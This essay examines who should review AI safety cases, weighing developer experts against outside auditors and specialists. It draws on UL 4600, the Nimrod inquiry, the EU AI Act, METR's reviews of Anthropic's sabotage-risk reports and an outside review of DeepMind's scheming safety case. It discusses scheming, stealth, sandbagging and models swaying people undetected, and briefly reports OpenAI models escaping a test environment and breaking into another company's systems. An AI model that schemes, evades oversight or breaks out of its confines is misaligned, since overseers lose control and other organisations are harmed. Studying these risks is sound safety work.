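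The experiments that Siddique cites offer partial support. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, but the consultants were not doing safety work. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed in an STPA hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses about hazards. These last two results measure the quality of the AI's output, not how many hazards a reviewer overlooks after reading it, and newer models may do much better.

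Siddique offers assessors three questions:

- For each analysis, who worked first, and what had each person already seen?
- If the AI worked first, what evidence shows that it is good enough at comparable tasks?
- Which claims came from the AI, and did anyone do more than edit them?

A generalist can ask all three questions and request dated drafts to check the first and last answers. The second answer is harder to check because safety engineering has no accepted benchmark for it. The questions are useful even if the model's numbers are wrong, since an assessor should know whether anyone looked for hazards in the yard.

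### Knowing when to call a specialist

Supporters of legible evidence can accept much of this criticism and reply that a clear argument at least shows a generalist where to call in a specialist. If the truck's safety case has 200 claims and the diagram shows that six depend on the network's test results, the assessor can hire a statistician to examine those six. Without the diagram, the statistician might spend the first two days finding them.

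This works well when something looks doubtful, as the German images do, but badly for a leaked test set, because a high score on a neatly labelled data set gives a generalist no reason to suspect a problem. The developer also writes the argument and has an interest in making weak evidence look ordinary.

A fixed rule would help more than relying on the generalist's suspicion. The generalist could send a specialist every claim that depends on how the team collected, divided or counted its data, however convincing the claim looks. A small truck maker might then pay for two days of a statistician's time instead of five, but it would still need to find one.

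## The view that the developer's own experts should judge and outsiders should audit

The engineers who trained the network work for the truck's maker and know the network and its data better than any outsider. Supporters of a fourth view would therefore leave the technical judgement to them and have an independent person audit their work. The auditor would check that the engineers considered every listed hazard and that each claim can be traced to evidence.

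The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply. It says outside assessors can add independence and specialised expertise but can't replace the developer's own safety processes. The Forum's members benefit from that conclusion, but the point about knowledge is hard to dispute.

An auditor is also easier to find than a second machine-learning expert. Tracing a claim to a dated test report takes patience and experience with safety cases, which many conventional safety engineers have.

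### Two reviews under UL 4600

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, originally divided the work in almost exactly this way. It sets criteria for the safety case and leaves the vehicle's design to the developer. Much of it lists things to consider, from lightning strikes to black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac. The third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023), so the yard truck's maker could use it.

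ANSI/UL 4600 requires two reviews. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes the first edition's version of them in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide he last updated in September 2021. In a self-assessment, experts on the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor, who may be an employee, then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable.

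For example, the developer's engineers would decide whether 30,000 frames from 60 drives support the claim that the network detects anyone 12 metres ahead, and they would be responsible for noticing that the frames are repetitive. The independent assessor would check that a test report exists, that it covers the version of the network now in the truck, and that the team has dealt with the relevant items on the standard's list.

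The second edition changed this in March 2022. According to Koopman's post *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, an independent organisation now examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case. The organisation may be part of the developer if it operates at arm's length. The official list of changes, in Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), includes revised assessment requirements and a change in the name of the developer's own review from "self-audit" to "self-assessment".

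Koopman calls the new approach compatible with the old one, but it requires assessors to judge the substance of a detector test. They need to understand machine learning to do that, so the shortage that an audit was meant to avoid comes back. UL's overview lists risk analysis, data integrity, human-machine interaction and the validation of machine learning among the standard's topics, so an assessing organisation would need something like a coverage matrix. The overview doesn't give the level of knowledge needed for each topic, so the truck maker would have to work out the assessor's required competence from the standard itself, which is free to read online after registering.

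UL 4600 also leaves a lot of power with the developer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means in it. The truck maker could decide that missing one person in every thousand approaches is acceptable, and an auditor who checked only completeness could find no gaps in the argument for this.

The standard does not require a developer to show its safety case to anyone outside the company, so outsiders may never hear about the result. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". He still encouraged companies to hire an outside assessor.

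Some developers have had outsiders audit their safety cases. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme over several months. In June 2026 Edge Case, a safety consultancy, announced that it had spent three months auditing the safety case of Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, and had found it well structured and in line with industry practice. Both announcements are publicity. Edge Case, then called Edge Case Research, had worked with UL to start the standard, and Aurora had a seat on the panel that approved it. These ties don't show that the audit was biased, but people who know enough to judge driverless trucks have often worked alongside the people who build them.

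### Noticing a fault and insisting on it

A reviewer has to notice a fault and then report it, even when the report is unwelcome. Noticing depends mostly on competence and access, and reporting mostly on independence. If *k* is the chance of noticing a serious fault and *i* is the chance of insisting on the finding once it is made, the reviewer stops the fault with probability *k* × *i*.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the truck's own engineer would notice 90% of serious faults but, with a launch date approaching, would insist on fixing only half of those. She would stop 45% of serious faults (0.9 × 0.5). An outside specialist who sees only the finished documents might notice 40% and insist on fixing 95% of those, which would stop 38%. An outside auditor who checks completeness might notice 10% and, insisting at the same 95% rate, stop 9.5%.

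| Arrangement | Serious faults stopped |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 45% |
| Engineer and completeness auditor | 50% |
| Engineer and outside specialist | 66% |
| Engineer with protected dissent, and completeness auditor | 75% |
| Engineer with protected dissent, and outside specialist | 83% |

The last two rows assume that the company protects engineers who object, so the engineer insists on 80% of the faults she notices. With these numbers, protecting her does more good than replacing the auditor with a specialist, because she was keeping quiet about more than the specialist could add. The table also assumes that the two reviewers miss faults independently, which is unlikely if the specialist relies on the engineer's account of the data.

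### The Nimrod safety case

This kind of arrangement failed in a well-documented British case long before machine learning was common in safety-critical systems. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

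Three organisations drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team managed the work and finished it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

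BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The duct that probably started the fire was among them. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that the task was finished and did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's representative at the key meeting was poorly briefed, and QinetiQ later endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated the duct's fire risk as tolerable.

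Some of these were failures of competence. The ministry had given the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and had involved too few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The later rating of the duct was a technical misjudgement. An auditor checking only for completeness would have passed it because the box now had an entry.

BAE's concealment was a failure of candour by a company with a contract to complete, and a reviewer who relied less on its word would have been better protected. QinetiQ's failure is harder to classify. QinetiQ was a separate company with plenty of aviation engineers, so it appeared to have both knowledge and independence. Haddon-Cave found its approach lax and compliant, and it had never settled what its role was. QinetiQ also had not read the report, so it could not have noticed any faults in it.

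The case therefore damages the fourth view less than it first appears to. An ordinary completeness audit, done honestly, would have found the open hazards in an afternoon. Haddon-Cave also recommended that future safety cases be "home-grown", because the people who run a system know it best. But an audit would not have caught the second half of the failure, when the ministry's team rated the duct as tolerable. Only someone who knew enough about fuel leaks and hot pipes could have objected to that rating.

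### What Europe asks of AI developers

The conflict between knowledge and independence is sharper for general-purpose models, because few people outside the companies have worked on the largest ones. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of models with "systemic risk" (very capable models whose harms could spread widely) to evaluate them and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how a company can show that it complies.

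The code relies on insiders first. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's Commitment 8, which requires each company to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, the owners manage a risk and the assurance staff check that they do so properly. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, computing power and information, and promote a culture in which they take a balanced approach to risk.

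Companies that sign the code also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or an early search has failed to find anyone suitable. The second exception makes sense in a field this small, but it means a shortage of qualified people can excuse a company from outside review.

There is still no settled definition of a qualified and independent evaluator. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its report on the workshop in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the Office wants a system for scoring evaluators on both qualities. Evaluators should have expertise in the subject, such as biology or computer security, and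 skill in evaluating models, and they should be free from the company's managerial, financial and operational influence.

Scoring skill and independence separately is sensible, because a strong result on one can't then hide a weak result on the other. A former employee who still holds shares in the company might score very well on skill and badly on financial independence. The participants asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the Office says its views may change.

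The Office is also considering placing outside evaluators within companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on these "embedded" evaluators, who would get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. They would learn much of what insiders know but could also become loyal to the company, and the Office asks whether they should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. It also asks how to judge evaluators whose best work is confidential, since an evaluator may have found a serious flaw in a model and be unable to tell anyone.

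### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has published unusually detailed accounts of how such access works. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited METR to review reports that resemble safety cases. In them, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their users' or developer's intentions.

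METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the first round, which ran from August to October 2025. A small METR team received the full report, including passages that Anthropic planned to remove before publication, along with a draft review by another Anthropic team. The METR team could ask staff questions in a shared chat channel. METR also sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or explain, such as that it had told METR about every model ability that mattered.

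In one checklist answer, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers use as evidence of how a model reaches its decisions. METR's request for details prompted Anthropic's staff, the only people who could check, to look again. They found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and Anthropic revised parts of its report.

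METR had less success checking other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, which is a good way to find inconsistencies, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into newer models.

The second round concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, then revised its report after reading METR's draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated 15 of the report's claims separately on whether Anthropic had presented its information adequately and whether its reasoning supported the claim. METR judged the information sufficient for all 14 claims to which that rating applied, but found significant issues with the reasoning for 7 of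 the 15.

"Adequate information" is close to what an auditor would check, though it is not quite the same as completeness. An auditor working to the first edition of UL 4600 might have found little to report here, but reviewers who understood the subject had substantial objections to nearly half of the claims. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

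METR's objection to a staff survey shows the difference between judging evidence and auditing it. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and thought a small survey would not reliably detect worrying new abilities. An auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place and that the final count was zero.

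A third review, which METR (2026) published in May, was harsher. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the company if it had relied on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

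These reviews are good evidence that outsiders with access can find weaknesses that a developer's experts left in, but weaker evidence that such a review could stop an unsafe release. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR finished the second review, and METR said it would have been less confident without that uneventful record. A board deciding whether to release a model has no such record, and nobody should test whether a truck can detect pedestrians by driving it among them for a few weeks.

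### Blind spots, deadlines and weak arguments

A developer's experts tend to share the assumptions they are supposed to question. If the truck's engineers divided their video frames at random because they thought this was good practice, they will probably approve their own split, and the auditor will find it fully documented. Checking more carefully won't help much, since the engineers would be looking for mistakes they already know about. Someone who learned the subject elsewhere is more likely to notice the problem, provided they can see how the team made its data sets. Anthropic's corrected answer suggests that one or two well-chosen questions can sometimes be enough.

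Commercial pressure affects even experts who see the problem. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when AI companies assess their own models. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objects in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

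Supporters of the fourth view can answer by proposing protected dissent. The truck maker could let every engineer who takes part in the self-assessment attach a written objection that goes straight to the independent assessor and that no manager can remove. An auditor with no knowledge of machine learning could still check that each objection had received an answer. The engineers would need protection against dismissal, and one who hopes for promotion may keep quiet anyway. METR's interviews had a similar limit. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its company chat, and although METR could also approach others, people who worry about their jobs are the least likely to come forward.

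Protected dissent also doesn't help when all the engineers make the same mistake. The auditor then receives a complete, traceable and unanimous argument and has no way to tell whether it is weak. The second edition of UL 4600 addresses this by requiring an independent judgement of the substance. A developer that accepts this requirement has largely adopted the team view, in which its own experts provide the evidence and outside specialists judge it. Outsiders have now reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic's reports, so some large developers will accept outside judgement, at least when they choose the reviewers.

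Publication would let other specialists check the reviewers too, but the developer usually controls it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's second review, under an arrangement that both treated as a pilot, but did not. METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information, and it wants future pre-publication reviews to cover only redactions. Outside review can also be optional. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

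Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that publishing results is not enough, because companies also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible but leave companies free to make them. The truck's maker could do something similar without revealing its network, by publishing its definition of a missed person, the number of separate drives in its tests, the results for each kind of weather, and any objection that its engineers had not withdrawn.

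## Whether reviewers with machine-learning knowledge find more

If adding a machine-learning specialist to the yard truck's review didn't change the findings, the truck's maker wouldn't need to pay for her. A team with a coverage matrix hires her because it expects her to find faults that her colleagues would miss. Supporters of legible evidence think a good file would let generalists find many of those faults. METR's reviews of Anthropic can't show whether specialists find more, because no panel of safety generalists read the same reports for comparison. Some evidence comes from a review that mixed safety engineers with AI specialists, and some from experiments on people who check medical papers and software.

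### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (enough knowledge of its own circumstances to exploit them). DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model was not capable enough to scheme successfully.

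*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six outside reviewers assessed DeepMind's argument. Their backgrounds were in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do). For some, it was their first safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

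The team used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Like Adelard's templates, it relies on explicit arguments and defeaters. An argument may depend on a "theory", a general account of why a method works and under what conditions, and reviewers check that those conditions hold. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

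Every member first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then checked the scope of the claim, drew up a model of the system and brainstormed ways it could cause harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every step and criticised each other's work.

### What each background contributed

An experienced safety engineer who had never trained a model could have raised several of the team's main objections. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm but did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own criteria: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also did not supply a system model showing which tools, controls and people surrounded the language model. Its claim covered "internal deployment", which could have meant DeepMind alone or all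 of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

The safety case also lacked a criticality analysis, which engineers use to decide how strong the evidence needs to be. In the car industry, this analysis considers how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it and whether anyone could control it. The reviewers did their own analysis and arrived at a high rating, because Google's products reach billions of people and overseers would struggle to control a model that hid what it was doing.

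The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless those people are exceptionally stealthy. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a proper counter-example.

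Other objections required knowledge of how people test AI models. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file to finish a job. The reviewers concluded that the 11 tests amounted to about three. The truck's 30,000 frames have the same weakness, because they came from only 60 drives. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought only two gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and two others counted weakly against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

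The team's most serious doubt was whether the test results would carry over to real use. DeepMind mostly tested the model on its own, in single sessions. The version an employee uses might have tools, a memory of earlier sessions and instructions with many details about the company's systems, which could give the model the awareness it lacked in the tests. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

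To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with dangerous stealth fails it 80% of the time because the test also requires good planning. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks dangerous stealth by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. If the stealthy model failed just 10% of the time, the multiplier would be 9.5. These figures are invented, and the reviewers published none of their own because they would have been too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

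Safety engineering helped the reviewers state this doubt more precisely. Their model of the system had 11 components, including the person who sets the task and the person who approves the result, but DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. A reviewer who knew about AI tests but had never diagrammed a system this way might have asked for better tests of the language model.

The published list of defeaters gives a rough idea of what outsiders added. Ten of its 20 entries were already in DeepMind's own paper. Outsiders added three of the eight entries about the tests, and seven of the 12 about the scope of the claim, the routes to harm and human oversight. These counts are weak evidence because the entries differ in importance. But DeepMind has plenty of people who understand AI tests, so it makes sense that outsiders found more to add on other subjects. At a truck maker whose engineers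 mostly know brakes, outsiders could easily have more to add about the AI tests.

### Who saw the problems first

Barrett and colleagues report that, on the first reading, how readily a team member saw problems was "clearly correlated" with that person's experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance. Members wrote their notes separately, before they could influence one another, although all of them had studied the assurance method the week before. The combined notes already contained many of the team's later findings.

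This is weak evidence that machine-learning knowledge in particular makes a difference. The paper gives no figure for the correlation, and with only six people a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The observation also combines three kinds of experience. Perhaps the members with long experience in safety assurance found nearly everything and knowledge of machine learning added nothing.

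The review as a whole has similar limits. No second panel of generalists examined the same case, and nobody knows how many flaws the case had, so some of the objections could be false alarms. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which is good practice but tends to produce a longer list of objections. They also judged the value of their own work, using a method that one of the authors had helped to invent.

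The reviewers had so little contact with DeepMind that some findings were also hard to interpret. They couldn't tell whether missing documents existed inside the company, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but a missing criticality analysis matters much less if DeepMind meant to publish research.

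### A statistician joins the panel

Medical journals have a similar problem to the yard truck's assessors. Their reviewers are usually clinicians who know the disease well but may not notice bad data analysis. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial of whether adding a statistician helps. The trial used 129 papers submitted to the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* in 2004 and 2005.

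Each paper went to two clinical reviewers. A computer then assigned it to one of four groups: no further help, a statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the clinicians use a checklist, or both. Two evaluators who did not know which group a paper was in scored it before and after review on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180. The main analysis covered 115 papers, whose average score before review was 84.5.

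| Group | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 4.5 to 4.7 in the two groups without a statistician |
| Clinicians and a statistician | 9.1 to 11.3 in the two groups with one |

The statistician added an estimated 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7), roughly doubling the improvement. The gains were largest for items where one would expect a statistician to help, such as the description of quantitative methods and study design. The checklist added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

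This closely resembles adding a machine-learning specialist to a panel of safety generalists, because a specialist in one kind of evidence joins people who know the subject. But there are two important differences. Papers with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two, so part of the gain may have come from the extra reader. The scale also measured how well the authors reported their work. A truck's safety case could describe a leaked test set clearly, and the assessor would still need to notice the leak.

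Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined this trial with an earlier, smaller one. Together, the trials suggest that including a statistician among the reviewers raises the quality of the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.98. With an effect of that size, an average paper reviewed with a statistician would score better than about 72% of papers reviewed without one. *Medicina Clínica* ran both trials, so the result depends on one journal's reviewers and authors.

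Statistical training also seems to help individual reviewers. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data showing that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, since these reviewers may differ from others in other ways, and editors may simply like statistical comments.

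### Defects in software and in requirements

*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) analysed an experiment in which developers at Lucent Technologies carried out 88 inspections of new code over 18 months. For each inspection, a researcher drew a team of one, two or four reviewers at random from a pool of 11 regular inspectors. Larger teams and repeated sessions did not find significantly more defects. Which reviewers took part, the code's size and its function together explained about half of the variation in defects found, while how the team organised the inspection explained about 2%.

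Who does the reviewing therefore matters, but the experiment can't show why. A later paper, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), summarises work by Porter's group as showing that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. The 1997 manuscript doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers left experience out of the analysis because they had no ready measure of it, and everyone in the pool had at least five years with the organisation and a similar background. The experiment is more useful as a warning to lead assessors against trying to make up for missing knowledge by adding more people of the same kind.

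Thongtanunam (2017) looked at knowledge more directly, using records of code reviews. Modules were more likely to have later defects when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. This could be because experts catch more mistakes, or because difficult or neglected modules have few experts and many defects, whoever reviews them.

*The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections* (Carver, Nagappan and Page, 2008) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which more than 70 professionals looked for defects in a requirements document. Those with degrees unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer scientists. Neither a higher degree nor previous experience in industry made a significant difference. Of the kinds of work experience the researchers examined, only writing requirements helped.

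Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Again, people with degrees related to software engineering did worse. This time the company and the inspector's experience and command of English also mattered.

The experiments couldn't assign degrees at random, and a historian who gets a job at Microsoft may be unusually good at careful reading. Still, two experiments with similar results are a good reason not to assume that reviewers with more technical knowledge always find more. Participants looked for mistakes in descriptions of what a system should do, which is like judging whether "detect people in the truck's path" covers a leg behind a container. The yard manager may well be better at that than a machine-learning engineer.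 Spotting near-identical frames in both training and test data is a different task, and we can't predict from the requirements experiments who would be better at it.

### Short courses and checklists

If a day's training enabled reviewers to find what a specialist finds, the truck's maker would have a cheap solution. In the best test of this, researchers planted errors in a paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial that randomised 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Some received training, either face to face or through self-study materials.

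Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review from an international network that assesses medical evidence, reports the result of what appears to be the same trial. Among 418 reviewers, those with training found an average of 3.25 of nine errors (36%), compared with 2.7 (30%) for those without. The difference was 0.55 errors, with a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.90. Cochrane has little confidence in the size of the effect. Training made little or no difference to how highly others rated the reviews.

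A first course might help the yard manager more than training helped these reviewers, because she would be learning a new subject and they were brushing up on a familiar one. But the *BMJ*'s reviewers already knew how medical studies work and still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors after training.

Checklists have done no better. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) compared people who read code with a checklist and people who read it in their own way, and found no significant difference in how well they found defects, how long they took or how many false positives they reported. The checklist suggested to clinicians in the Spanish trial also had no significant effect, although nobody asked them whether they had used it.

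This weakens the case for replacing the specialist with a list of questions. It does less to weaken the case for having developers present their evidence more clearly, because a method such as AMLAS changes the evidence itself, whereas a checklist only gives the reviewer an aid for assessing it.

### A trial with planted flaws

To test directly whether reviewers with machine-learning knowledge find more flaws, researchers could plant known flaws in a truck's safety case and give it to panels of four. Half the panels, chosen at random, would have three safety generalists and a machine-learning specialist, and the rest would have four safety generalists. Keeping the panels the same size would rule out the effect of an extra reader, which might explain the difference in the Spanish trial. All panels would get the same documents and two days to review them.

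The planted flaws should come from both fields. One might be a random split of near-identical frames into training and test data, and another a hazard list that omits repair crews in live lanes. The panels with a specialist have one generalist fewer, so they could find more of the data flaws and fewer of the hazard flaws. People who don't know who sat on each panel would compare the panel's report with the list of flaws. They should also count objections to sound parts of the safety case, because a panel that objected to everything would find every flaw.

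Suppose the main question is whether a panel reports the leaked test data, and the researchers want to distinguish a detection rate of 30% without a specialist from 60% with one. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size. The usual formula for the number of panels in each group, *n*, gives

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42.

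The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.45 is the average of the two detection rates. The trial would need 84 panels, or 336 people, 42 of them machine-learning specialists. At two days each, they would work 672 days in total, about three years of one person's working time. If every panel worked as long as DeepMind's outside reviewers, the total would be 28 years. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more panels, about 163 in each group to distinguish 30% from 45%.

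Planting ten flaws in each case would save money, but the results within a panel would resemble one another. A panel with a sharp specialist will tend to find many of the ten, and a tired panel will miss many, so each additional flaw provides less information than a new panel would. Counting every flaw as a separate trial would give 50 results from five panels in each group, but these may be less informative than the 42 separate trials required.

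Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of flaws per panel and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same panel. If *ρ* is 0.3, ten flaws give a divisor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 50 results provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones. The researchers would need about 16 panels in each group. That is still far fewer than 42, but the comparison would measure the average over ten flaws, which could hide a specialist's success with data leaks. The trials that Cochrane reviewed counted reviewers or manuscripts, not individual errors. The 418 *BMJ* reviewers together had 3,762 chances to spot an error, but the sample size was still 418. For the same reason, a specialist who sat on five panels would make those panels less independent.

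Researchers could add a third group of panels, each with four generalists who had taken a short course, to test whether training can replace the specialist. If the course raised detection of the leaked data only from 30% to 36%, the average gain in the *BMJ* trial, they would need about 960 panels in each group to find the difference.

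## Whether enough qualified reviewers exist or can be trained

A trial with 84 panels would need 42 machine-learning specialists for two days each. A law requiring such a specialist on every safety assessment would need them all year round, and would fail if nobody could hire them.

People who complain about a shortage of reviewers often mean a shortage of authorised bodies. A notified body could employ three excellent test statisticians and still be unable to assess a yard truck under a new law, because its government hasn't set up the office that would designate it. Governments can fix that with money and paperwork in a year or two, but a shortage of qualified statisticians would take much longer to fix.

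### Thirty-six people in Brussels

On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and evaluate them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation from September, which put the Office's AI safety unit, probably the same one, at about 40 people and found that the Office was still building up the technical knowledge it needed.

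The outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months, so 36 people doing nothing else could complete 108 reviews of that size in a year (36 × 12 / 4). But that review covered only one kind of risk. If each model needed reviews for four kinds of risk, and legal work and correspondence took half of everyone's time, the unit could review 13 or 14 models a year. That might be enough for the handful of companies that build the largest models, provided that the 36 include people who know each subject, but we can't tell whether they do from the total headcount.

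Extra staff would not resolve uncertainty about the Office's legal powers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It was unclear whether the Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### Why Europe delayed its high-risk rules

The EU was not ready for its high-risk AI rules on products such as medical devices, so it postponed them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date of the high-risk rules for uses listed in the Act itself from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by certain other safety laws, it moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

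*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official reasons. Technical standards and national arrangements for supervising AI and assessing products were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

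According to the news site Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their supervising authorities by June 2026. Forkast calls this the main reason for the delay, although the recital doesn't rank the causes. EPRS (2026) also lists late designation of authorities and assessment bodies among the "critical bottlenecks" raised in consultations. None of these official reasons is a lack of people who understand machine learning, which makes the delay weaker evidence of a skills shortage.

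Harmonised standards affect how many reviewers Europe needs. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows these standards avoid using a notified body, and the recitals confirm that this option remains when the product contains high-risk AI. Each missing standard therefore means more work for notified bodies.

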